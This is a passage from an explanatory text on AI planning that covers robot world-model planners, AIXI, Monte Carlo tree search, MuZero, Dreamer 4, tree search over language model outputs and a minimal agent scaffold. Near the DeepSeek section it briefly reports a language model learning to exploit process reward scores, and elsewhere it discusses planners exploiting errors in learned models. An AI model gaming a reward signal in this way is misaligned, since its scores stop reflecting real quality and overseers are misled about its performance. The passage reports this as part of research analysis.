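4. Move the random distribution towards the plans with the best scores, and repeat the first three steps, for ten rounds in all.
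5. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, take a new picture and start again.

The first four steps are the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure. The fifth step limits the effect of bad predictions, because each new picture replaces a predicted one.

The researchers tested the controller in two laboratories absent from its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model they had trained by behaviour cloning to reach goal images.

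| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC | Cloning with Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error, but most of the gaps are large. The controller needed 16 seconds to choose each action, while a version built on Cosmos, a video generation model, needed four minutes with a tenth as many candidates.

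In that timed comparison, each plan was only one action long. Such a planner can only take steps that bring the picture visibly closer to the goal, but picking up an object may first require moving away from its destination. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers therefore did the long-range planning themselves, supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner then found the movements to reach each goal. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

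### AIXI, the ideal case

With a perfect predictor and unlimited time, an agent could examine every possible future. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical description of such an agent. Its predictor combines all the computer programs that could be producing the agent's observations and rewards in response to its actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count more. The predictor discards programs that contradict the observations.

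AIXI then works out the value of each history *h* up to a fixed horizon:

value(*h*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*o*, *r* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + value(*h*, *a*, *o*, *r*)],

where the sum is over every possible observation *o* and reward *r*. It takes the action with the highest value, observes the result and calculates again. Like dynamic programming, the formula averages over chance events and maximises only over the agent's own actions. The goal enters through the reward, which arrives as part of the input. The programs take actions as inputs and don't predict them, so AIXI treats its own actions as interventions and avoids self-delusion.

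No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can calculate its predictions exactly. Even if one could, there would be too many futures to search. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4²⁰ (about a trillion) possible 20-step futures. A practical planner replaces the set of all programs with one learned model and leaves most of the futures unsearched.

### Monte Carlo tree search

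Monte Carlo tree search is a way to decide which futures to ignore. It builds a tree with the present situation at the root and a branch for each action. Every round has four steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, follow the most promising branch at each point until the path leaves the tree.
2. *Expansion.* Add the new situation to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* Estimate its value, either by playing on quickly to the end or with a trained value model.
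4. *Backup.* Pass the estimate back along the path and update the average value and the number of visits for every action on it.

In the version that DeepMind's game-playing programs made standard, the selection step picks the action with the highest

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q* is the average value found so far, *P* is a prior probability for the action, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the situation, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of those visits in which the search took the action. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores.

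Suppose *c* = 1 and the search has visited a position 16 times. It tried move A 15 times, with an average value of 0.5, and move B once, with a value of 0.4. The prior probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A scores 0.5 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.7, and B scores 0.4 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.8. Although B looks worse so far, the search tries it next because it has hardly been examined. After a few hundred rounds, the program plays the move it has visited most.

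The prior can come from a pure predictor, such as a model that predicts human chess moves. The search treats the predicted moves as candidates and checks their consequences.

### Where the goal enters

In chess, the rules determine the result of each move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a substitute for the rules. One network converts the recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. Another predicts the next hidden state and the reward from a hidden state and an action. A third outputs the prior and the value for the tree search, which takes place entirely among hidden states.

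MuZero is trained to predict rewards, later results and the moves that its search preferred. Its hidden state does not have to resemble the board or the screen. MuZero reached the level of DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, although AlphaZero's search used the rules. But because MuZero's model is trained for a particular goal, its hidden state need not keep details that affect neither the reward nor the choice of moves. The model may therefore be of little use for another purpose.

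The Trajectory Transformer keeps the goal outside its predictor. It converts states, actions and rewards into tokens and learns to predict the next token, as a language model does. It generates sequences by beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial sequences, keeps the best and repeats. Ranking sequences by probability produces imitation. To plan, the Trajectory Transformer ranks them by predicted return instead, without changing the predictor. As Zhu explains, a policy, a world model and a model that infers actions from their results are all conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and observations.

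This conversion is about as small as possible, but it brings back the problem of luck. Each candidate sequence contains only one sampled outcome for each chance event. If the planner samples several hundred futures of the gamble with a 1% chance of paying 100, the gamble probably pays in at least one of them, and the planner ranks that future above the sure 10. To avoid this, a planner has to average over several outcomes of the same actions, as AIXI's formula does.

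Agents in the Dreamer line compare futures during training. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning in episodes that the world model generates, and it then acts without searching. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third Dreamer was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a special curriculum, but it had to play the game itself for up to 100 million steps. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not interact with the game during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

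Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then learns a policy that predicts the players' actions, and a model that predicts the rewards for 20 tasks. In the last phase, it starts from a recorded moment, and the policy chooses actions while the world model predicts the frames that follow. Training makes actions more likely if they earned more predicted reward than expected, and less likely if they earned less. A penalty for diverging from the original policy that imitated the players keeps the behaviour reasonable, as in the reward training of language models.

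Two design choices guard against bias in the world model's predictions. The model receives the actions but not the task, because being given the task "find a diamond" might make it predict that a diamond is more likely to be near. It is also trained only on an unselected sample of sequences, without the extra sequences in the training data in which a player completed a task, because these would make its predictions too optimistic.

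Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A cloned policy built on Gemma 3, a Google model that reads text and images, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. Imagined practice therefore helped a good deal, and most at the hardest stages. Still, experienced human players find a diamond in about 20 minutes on average, and the researchers gave Dreamer 4 the order of the intermediate tasks.

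Most of what this agent learned about its world came from plain video prediction, and its world model needed few action labels. With labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model achieved 85% or 100% of the improvement that a full set of labels gave, depending on the measure of picture quality.

These designs differ in how easily someone can redirect them.

| System | When it compares futures | What a new goal requires |
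|---|---|---|
| AIXI | before every action | a different reward signal |
| MuZero | before every action | retraining, including the predictor |
| Trajectory Transformer | before every action | predictions of the new reward |
| Dreamer 4 | during training | new reward labels and more imagined practice |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | before every action | a new photograph |

Changing the goal differs from changing the effects of actions. If someone reversed the robot's controls, V-JEPA 2-AC would keep planning with its old predictions until its developers retrained it. By the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, a planner with a frozen world model therefore adapts only to the extent that its input reveals the change and its model can use that information.

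### Newer robot planners

Robot planners of this kind improved quickly in 2026, mainly through better predictors. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around separate objects, succeeded 86.1% of the time on a set of robot-arm tasks with visual goals, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to Meta's original model. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor, while keeping its image features and its way of scoring plans, raised its success rate to 58.3%. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) adds information about touch. Its planner grasped and lifted an object in 43 of 50 attempts, compared with 27 for V-JEPA 2.1 with the same search settings and controller.

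Although these figures come from the new systems' own developers, they consistently indicate that the predictor was the bottleneck, because the results changed a great deal while the planning loop stayed much the same.

Prediction can also help a robot that imitates demonstrations instead of planning. In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train one network to predict future features and another to imitate demonstrated actions, using the first network's internal signals as input. The robot doesn't compare alternatives, and its goal is an instruction that the human demonstrators also followed. On a real robot with two arms, this method succeeded in 45% of attempts at two tasks. The rate rose to 80% when the researchers first trained the predictor on other robot videos without action labels.

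### Selecting the model's errors

A planner picks the plan with the best *predicted* result, which favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose that 1,000 plans are all worth 0 and the model scores each with a random error from a standard normal distribution. The best score will be about 3.2 on average, but the chosen plan is still worth 0. Searching more plans here raises the best score without improving the chosen plan. The best score averages about 1.5 with ten plans and nearly 4.9 with a million.

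Real plans differ in value, so part of a high score is usually deserved. If true values and errors are independent and normal around zero, the deserved share is

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has a score of about 4.6 but a true value of about 2.3. A perfect model would have found a plan with a value of 3.2. Search still helps here, but less than the score indicates.

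As with best-of-*n* sampling and a flawed evaluator, a longer search can lead to worse plans when the model is much worse at judging some plans than others. Suppose 99% of plans are familiar, with values that follow a standard normal distribution, and the model scores them without error. The other 1% are strange and worth zero, and the model's errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 3. With ten candidates, a strange plan is rarely among them, and the chosen plan is worth about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 candidates, about ten are strange, and one of those gets the highest score about three-quarters of the time. The average value of the chosen plan then falls to about 0.8.

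*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports this pattern in published world models. In one task, Wall, the agent must move through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates per round, and the researchers ran its current plan in a simulator after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

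They also measured how much of a predicted difference between two candidates carried over to the simulator. The average was 85% at round 10 but only 44% at round 20. The formula for the deserved share suggests that this drop occurs because the remaining candidates differ less in true quality as the search narrows, so errors account for more of the differences in score.

Faulty data was part of the cause on Wall. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved only one. The model therefore underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing oversized actions. The model's ordinary test error was normal, so it didn't reveal the fault. But faulty data can't be the whole explanation, because in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that the researchers tried, planners lost at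 least 14% of the problems they had solved.

Several remedies are common. The table gives success rates for the final plan on Wall, a second two-room maze, and a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

| Planner | Wall | Cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Three times as many candidates | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Actions kept within the range of the data | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
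| Search stopped early | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Check on the actions (below) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

V-JEPA 2-AC keeps actions within the familiar range by limiting each movement to about 13 centimetres. This kind of precaution fails when a plan combines ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

Another remedy is to train several models and penalise plans for which their predictions differ. With five models, this raised success on Wall to 0.61. The penalty catches errors that vary from model to model but not errors they all share, and all five may well have learned the same mistake from the same faulty positions.

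Tian and colleagues propose the check in the last row. A small network takes two successive predicted states and infers the total action that would lead from one to the other. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match, such as a plan that calls for a large push when the predicted states show a small movement. The check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time, but it helps only where the search goes wrong without it. On a task in which one planner lost few of its solved problems, the check lowered success from 0.67 to 0.52, though the researchers advise against using it there. Their test for whether a planner needs the check requires carrying out many plans, which is easy in a simulator but possibly dangerous elsewhere.

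Replanning every few actions hides much of the problem, but it can't help if the first mistake is irreversible. On Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds, planning a second time brought success to 0.88 without any check. On the cube task, replanning reached only 0.70, and adding the check raised this to 0.81.

Correcting the model is a more thorough remedy. With corrected positions, the planner succeeded on 82% of the Wall problems. MuZero and the earlier Dreamers get corrections by acting in the real environment. When a plan exploits a model error, carrying it out produces the data needed to correct that error, but the agent must make the mistake at least once. Dreamer 4 instead stays close to recorded behaviour, which avoids such mistakes but limits how far it can improve on that behaviour.

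Judging a plan by its predicted future doesn't work. Tian and colleagues found that no score they computed from the predictions could reliably separate failed plans from successful ones, because the search had already selected futures that looked successful. They expect the same problem wherever a planner optimises against a learned model, including a learned reward model.

### What a competent agent must contain

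A world model and a goal are enough to derive a plan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a converse, which is that a world model can be derived from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. Their assumptions are:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
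- The agent sees the whole state, takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness.
- Goals consist of up to *n* sub-goals in order, or of a choice between such sequences. For every one of them, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

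√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. In the diary example, these could be about the probability of arriving dry with an umbrella in the rain, which is 0.95. The agent receives a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can begin with one action and then arrive dry *at most k* times in 100 such attempts, or begin with another action and arrive dry *more than k* times. It can't influence how often the umbrella works, so it can only pick the likelier bet, and its first action reveals its choice.

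An optimal agent bets on "more than *k*" up to *k* = 94 and on "at most *k*" from 95 onwards. An observer who raises *k* one step at a time sees the switch at 95 and takes 95/100 as the estimate. Even an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) has to switch at 94, 95 or 96, because switching anywhere else would put it below that rate. These bets involve 201 sub-goals, and the general error bound for that number is about 0.03.

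The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To stay dry this morning, the robot needs to know only that taking the umbrella is better than leaving it, not how much better. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for the next step.

They conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, and that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model. This supports the view that prediction is a large part of competence. But the rest may also be large, because planning far ahead can be very hard even with a perfect model, as AIXI's trillion futures suggest. The proof also shows only that a general agent must have learned a predictor, not that a predictor contains an agent.

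The theorem also leaves open whether the agent *uses* a world model. It shows that the policy contains the information, which might be spread over many separate habits. Richens and colleagues hope that developers could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check the safety of its plans, but this check could miss rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound with 201 sub-goals and δ = 0.5 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard while treating a rare disaster as impossible, and the extracted model would omit it too.

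Few real agents meet the standard for every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, all the trained agents failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. It is unclear how well the method would work in an environment as large as Minecraft, let alone the real world.

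*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that a less general agent is enough. It also shows that the transition probabilities can't be recovered from the agent's choices if every state looks the same to the agent, because the best policy then doesn't depend on those probabilities.

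## Tree search over language model outputs

A robot's planner has to predict what the arm will do. A program that searches over text escapes this problem, because adding a sentence to a text always produces the same longer text. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field, therefore treat the text as a deterministic environment. The parts of an agent's problem then become:

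| Part | In a tree of text |
|---|---|
| State | the question and the reasoning written so far |
| Action | the next piece of reasoning |
| Transition | adding that piece to the end |
| Value | an estimate of how likely the text is to end in a correct answer |

The language model suggests the actions, and ordinary code carries out the transitions. The value is harder to get because a predictor's probabilities measure how likely a text is, which can be very different from how good it is. The builder therefore has to supply an evaluator.

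The builder must also decide how much text counts as one action. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) used whole sentences for school mathematics, with at most six candidates at each of eight steps. That allows up to 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, paths. For another task they used single tokens, with 50 candidates at each of 64 steps, which gives about 10¹⁰⁹ paths. Using sentences keeps the tree small, but the search can't find a sentence that the model didn't sample. Some methods go further and make each node a complete solution, with branches leading to revisions of it.

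### One puzzle, step by step

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play it with the help of a short program. The program prompts the model for possible next equations, then prompts it to rate whether the numbers left after each equation can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It collects three ratings per candidate, keeps the five best candidates and repeats until, after three equations, only one number is left.

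For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first round might include these candidates:

| Equation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no |

The last column gives the true answers, which the model has to guess. If the program keeps the first candidate, the next round can produce 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and the last round can produce 4 × 6 = 24. A model that writes its solution straight through cannot recover if it begins with 4 + 9 = 13. When GPT-4 used chain of thought, which means writing out the steps before the answer, about 60% of its attempts had gone wrong by the end of the first equation.

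Yao and colleagues tested 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Answer without steps | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one correct answer among 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

These scores are now dated, and an ordinary program can solve the puzzle in an instant by trying all 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of equations. The experiment tested whether a language model could guide a search by its own judgement. It could, and most of the gain came from judging single steps, since keeping just one candidate at each step raised the score from 4% to 45%. GPT-4 needed no further training for this, although the version used was a chat model, which had already been trained beyond text prediction.

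The goal appears only in the instructions to the model. Replacing 24 with 25 in them would make the system pursue a different goal with the same model and code. This supports the view that agency is a thin layer, at least for problems where the model can recognise a promising step.

### Other sources of states and values

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced *Reasoning via Planning*, or RAP, for problems where text describes a changing world, such as blocks on a table. The language model first proposes an action, such as picking up the red block, and then predicts what the table will look like afterwards. Monte Carlo tree search explores these predicted states. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the reward for a step combines the probability that the model gives to the action with a score for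 how well the predicted state fits the goal. Like other methods that plan with a learned world model, RAP is vulnerable to prediction errors. If the predicted state omits a block that is on top of the red one, every plan that follows from that state contains the error.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), from *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), avoids mispredicted states by taking actions in a real environment and observing the results. The language model still scores how well each attempt is going, and the search stops when one succeeds. But trying a second branch requires returning to an earlier state, which is possible with a copy of a faulty program or a page in a web shop, but not with an email that has already been sent.

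Both methods prompt a general-purpose model to evaluate a state. Feng and colleagues instead train a value model for the task. They sample many answers to training questions, mark each one right or wrong, and train the value model to predict the final mark from every partial answer. If three in ten continuations of a partial answer are right, its value should be about 0.3. For a state *s*ₜ with target *z*ₜ, the training loss is the sum of (*v*(*s*ₜ) − *z*ₜ)² over the steps of each answer.

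The search results then become training data. The language model learns to imitate the successful answers, the value model learns from all the answers, and the search runs again with the improved models. Imitating successes is conditioning on success, as in the repeated conditioning described earlier, except that the search has made successes more common. Feng and colleagues report that this worked with models of 125 million to 7 billion parameters, and that their small value models were better evaluators than a prompted GPT-3.5.

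| Method | Source of the next state | Source of the value | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | text added to the end | the model's opinion | none |
| RAP | the model's prediction | action probability and a score for the predicted state | none |
| LATS | a real environment | the model's opinion, then the actual result | none |
| Feng and colleagues | text added to the end | a trained value model | value model, and optionally the language model |

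### How good the evaluator has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested how much depends on the evaluator by using an artificial one whose accuracy could be set. A language model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries or short programs to solve mathematics problems. The evaluator had access to the right answer, and returned the true score with a chosen probability and the reverse score otherwise. The paper compared tree search with re-ranking, its name for best-of-*n* with a few complete programs.

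When the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and surpassed that of re-ranking. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking.

One likely reason is that their search scored each step by the best score of any complete program that began with it. Suppose a step is a dead end and the search tries five completions, all wrong. If the evaluator mistakes a wrong program for a right one with probability 0.2, at least one of the five will get a top score with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. At an error rate of 0.1, the probability is 0.41. When this happens, the search spends its effort on the dead end. Planners with a flawed world model have the same problem.

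Most of the real evaluators fell short of the 90% threshold. Chen and colleagues measured how often each one scored a correct program above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo reached about 76% on both sets of database questions and 94% on school mathematics, while CodeLlama-13B reached 58% and 49% on the database sets and 62% on mathematics. Showing the evaluators the results of running the programs raised their accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on database queries and 8 on mathematics, but tree search still gained little over re-ranking. These accuracies are for old models. The 90% threshold may be less dated, though it comes from two kinds of task and one weak generator.

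Even perfect judgement of finished programs didn't guarantee a good search. With an evaluator that was always right, tree search correctly answered 29.3% of the harder set of database questions, while a method that repeatedly revised complete programs answered 32.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Until tree search finds a correct program, every step scores zero, so it has no basis for choosing between steps. In 12 of the 25 questions that only the revising method solved, tree search had chosen wrongly among steps with equal scores. A search therefore also needs some way to judge unfinished programs.

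Wei and colleagues' survey reaches a similar conclusion from later work. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer, studies routinely report gains of 10–40% over writing the most probable text. On open-ended tasks, the gains over a good simple method are usually marginal, and more search can make the results worse if the evaluator is unreliable. In a writing task that Yao and colleagues devised, for instance, GPT-4 had to write a coherent passage in which each paragraph ended with one of four unrelated sentences. The program had the model vote among its own plans, because nothing else could rank them. A longer search of this kind finds passages that GPT-4 ranks higher, but they are better only to the extent that its rankings reflect quality.

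### Proofs and exact checkers

Formal proof is a nearly ideal setting for tree search because a computer can check each step. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, the state is the list of statements still to prove. An action is a tactic, a command that simplifies a statement or replaces it with others. Lean rejects a tactic that doesn't apply and accepts the proof only when no statements remain. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual method, in which reinforcement learning rewards a model for completed proofs and a tree search tries the model's tactics and backtracks when they fail.

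AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, combines these parts in the manner of AlphaZero. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its network first learned from code and mathematical text by ordinary language modelling. Its search needed a change that chess doesn't require, because a tactic can split one statement into several. For example, induction splits a statement into a first case and a step from each case to the next. The tree marks each split with a special node, and the proof succeeds only if the search proves every branch below it.

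A mistaken value estimate can waste AlphaProof's time, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof. A longer search may not help, but it won't replace a good result with a worse one, as it did when the planners exploited errors in their world models. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a mistranslated problem can still have a valid proof.

Even with a predictor of mathematical text and an exact checker for finished proofs, AlphaProof still had a great deal to learn about which tactics lead toward a proof. Its developers trained it on a large collection of problems that a program had translated into formal statements. For difficult problems, they trained it further on the particular problem it was trying to solve.

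### Why DeepSeek gave up on trees

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried much the same approach as Feng and colleagues on ordinary written reasoning while developing its model R1, and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the attempt had failed. The researchers divided answers into smaller parts, used a value model to guide a search over them, and trained both the language model and the value model on what the search found.

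DeepSeek gave two reasons for abandoning tree search. The first was the size of the tree, since text has exponentially more possible continuations than a chess position. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that the researchers limited how often the search could extend each node, which could leave the model stuck in a local optimum. The second reason was the value model, which guides every step of the search, so its quality limits the quality of the text. DeepSeek found a good value model too hard to train for the loop to keep improving.

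DeepSeek also dropped process reward models, which score the individual steps of an argument. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and the language model learned to exploit the scores. DeepSeek succeeded instead with reinforcement learning on complete answers, using simple rules to check the result.

Some later training methods still use tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search inside reinforcement learning, dividing each answer into at most about 64 pieces of 256 tokens. But the benefit seems small so far. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6% on five sets of competition mathematics after reinforcement learning without trees, and 22.3% after training with standard tree search. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.0% and 53.3%.

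Searching while answering helped more, raising the scores of the two models trained without trees to 27.5% and 59.7%. That comparison favours the search, which makes several attempts at a question, while the lower figures are averages over single attempts. The search also judged answers only by whether they matched the most common answer so far, so some of the gain may come from voting, which requires no tree. Before any reinforcement learning, the same kind of search lowered the smaller model's score from 30.5% to 27.4%.

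### Duplicate branches and limited budgets

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the disappointing results to duplicates. In the puzzle above, starting with 13 − 9 and starting with 10 − 4 lead to the same solution with the steps in a different order. The problem is worse in prose, because a model can word one idea in many ways. Monte Carlo tree search gives rarely visited branches a bonus, so ten wordings of a poor idea receive ten separate bonuses.

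They prove how much this increases regret in a simple case, a slot machine with one best arm and several groups of inferior arms. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. If each inferior group contains *m* equivalent arms, the regret over a long run is *m* times as large as it would be if the arms in a group shared a count.

Their remedy uses the language model's internal representation of a passage to estimate how many times the search has visited it. On each visit, the program trains a small added network to predict a new random list of +1s and −1s from that representation. The best prediction for a passage seen *n* times is the average of its *n* lists. The expected mean square of that average is 1/*n*, so the reciprocal of the prediction's mean square gives an approximate count. Because similar passages have similar representations, visits to one also raise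 the count for the others.

Compared with standard tree search, using these shared counts in both training and answering raised average scores on competition mathematics from 27.8% to 32.8% for the larger model and from 62.1% to 66.5% for the smaller one. The gain was only about two points on questions that required looking things up. The trees for those questions had fewer than two distinct first branches on average, compared with about four in mathematics, so they had less duplication to remove. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the estimated counts match similarity of meaning only loosely.

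A cruder remedy is to merge similar branches and discard the leftovers. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to compare a method of this kind with one based on Monte Carlo tree search, allowing each method between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem.

| Problems with at least one complete answer (Math500, 8-billion-parameter model) | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
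|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 26.0% | 68.8% |
| Merging similar branches | 67.4% | 82.0% |

With the smallest budget, Monte Carlo tree search used up its tokens on 74% of the problems without finishing a single answer. It needs many samples before its value estimates are informative. The merging method answered sooner, but it used about 2,000 tokens per problem however many it was allowed. On 1,319 school problems, the smaller model ran out of branches in 1,308 and got only 24% right. Mahila and colleagues suspect that a smaller model represents different ideas more similarly, so a fixed merging threshold discards distinct ideas. Shared counts are safer in this respect because they postpone a familiar branch without deleting it.

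### Search inside a model's own text

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, often appear to search without any outside program. They propose a step, follow it, abandon it and try another. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether the models use the results of that search to make their choices. They used four-in-a-row, a game on a board of four rows and nine columns where players may place a piece in any empty cell.

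They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models, counting one model twice because it played at two levels of effort. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the player had considered. Its trees exactly matched a human's for 75% of the 140 traces checked, and most of the rest differed by about one node.

The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across the models, where a ply is one move by one player. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 plies for people, but inferred this from their moves rather than from written traces. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more games. After the analysis accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

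The researchers then asked which use of the tree best predicted the move that a model played. They scored positions by features such as unfinished rows and pieces near the centre. Suppose that move A leads to a position worth 5, but to one worth only 1 after the opponent's reply, while move B is worth 3 before and after. A short-sighted player chooses A, and a player who works back from the end of each line chooses B. A general formula covers both:

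value = (1 − γ) × score of the position now + γ × value of the best continuation,

where "best" means best for whoever is to move. The short-sighted player has γ = 0 and the far-sighted one γ = 1. For every model they could fit, γ came out near zero. Where the two extreme versions disagreed, the short-sighted one alone was right on 1,236 turns and the far-sighted one alone on 512. In people, the earlier research had found the opposite.

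In a further experiment on three models, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of a trace and had the model choose again.

| Text deleted, besides the final decision | Share of moves that changed, for each model |
|---|---|
| The whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The longest discussion of another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Only the deeper lookahead about the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
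| Nothing more about the chosen move's lookahead | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, but the deeper lines hardly matter once the text about the immediate move is there. But that text can contain a verdict, such as "this wins", that the model reached by looking ahead. So the experiment shows that the model doesn't need to reread the deeper lines, but not whether it used them the first time. The fitted formula is separate evidence that the model is short-sighted, though it assumes that the researchers' way of scoring positions resembles the model's. As Chen and colleagues point out, ignoring the deeper lines could be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable after a few moves.

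The study covers a single game, and its models with readable traces, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played in the tournament, but the analysis excludes them because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. The study can't establish whether the stronger models of 2026 look further ahead or make better use of what they find. It does show that a long trace full of lookahead is poor evidence of deep planning. The extra text can still be useful, since GPT-OSS-120B considered more moves and won more games at high effort than at medium effort with the same weights.

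## Scaffolds that run a language model in a loop

Tree search keeps several continuations and chooses among them. Most working language model agents follow only one, and a scaffold, ordinary program code that many papers call a harness, calls the model again after every step. The smallest useful scaffold takes six lines:

```
history = instructions + goal
repeat at most 50 times:
    step = model(history)
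    if step is "finished": stop
    result = run(step)
    history = history + step + result
```

The instructions explain how to issue commands to a computer, and `run` executes a command and returns whatever the computer prints. Suppose the goal is to make a failing test pass for a function that averages a list of numbers. An invented run might go like this:

| Round | Model's output | Result that the code appends |
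|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the tests | empty list: division by zero |
| 2 | show the function | it divides the sum by the length |
| 3 | return 0 for an empty list | file saved |
| 4 | run the tests | empty list: expected "none", got 0 |
| 5 | return "none" instead | file saved |
| 6 | run the tests | all tests pass |
| 7 | finished | |

The code gives the model a way to act, since without `run` the third output would only be a sentence about editing a file. It also calls the model again after each round, keeps the history as memory, and limits the loop to 50 rounds. Everything specific to the task comes from the model, which ran the tests before editing anything, changed its approach after the failure in round 4, and stopped once the tests passed.

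The criterion of success is a sentence in the history, and it affects the choice of action only through what the model has learned about how such histories continue. The scaffold's code never compares actions by their consequences, so if the model predicts careless work, the loop will carry it out.

The memory also uses many tokens, because the loop sends the whole history every round. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, ten rounds send 55,000 tokens in total and 100 rounds send about five million. Eventually the history no longer fits in the model's context window, and the code has to cut or summarise it.

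### ReAct, Auto-GPT and Voyager
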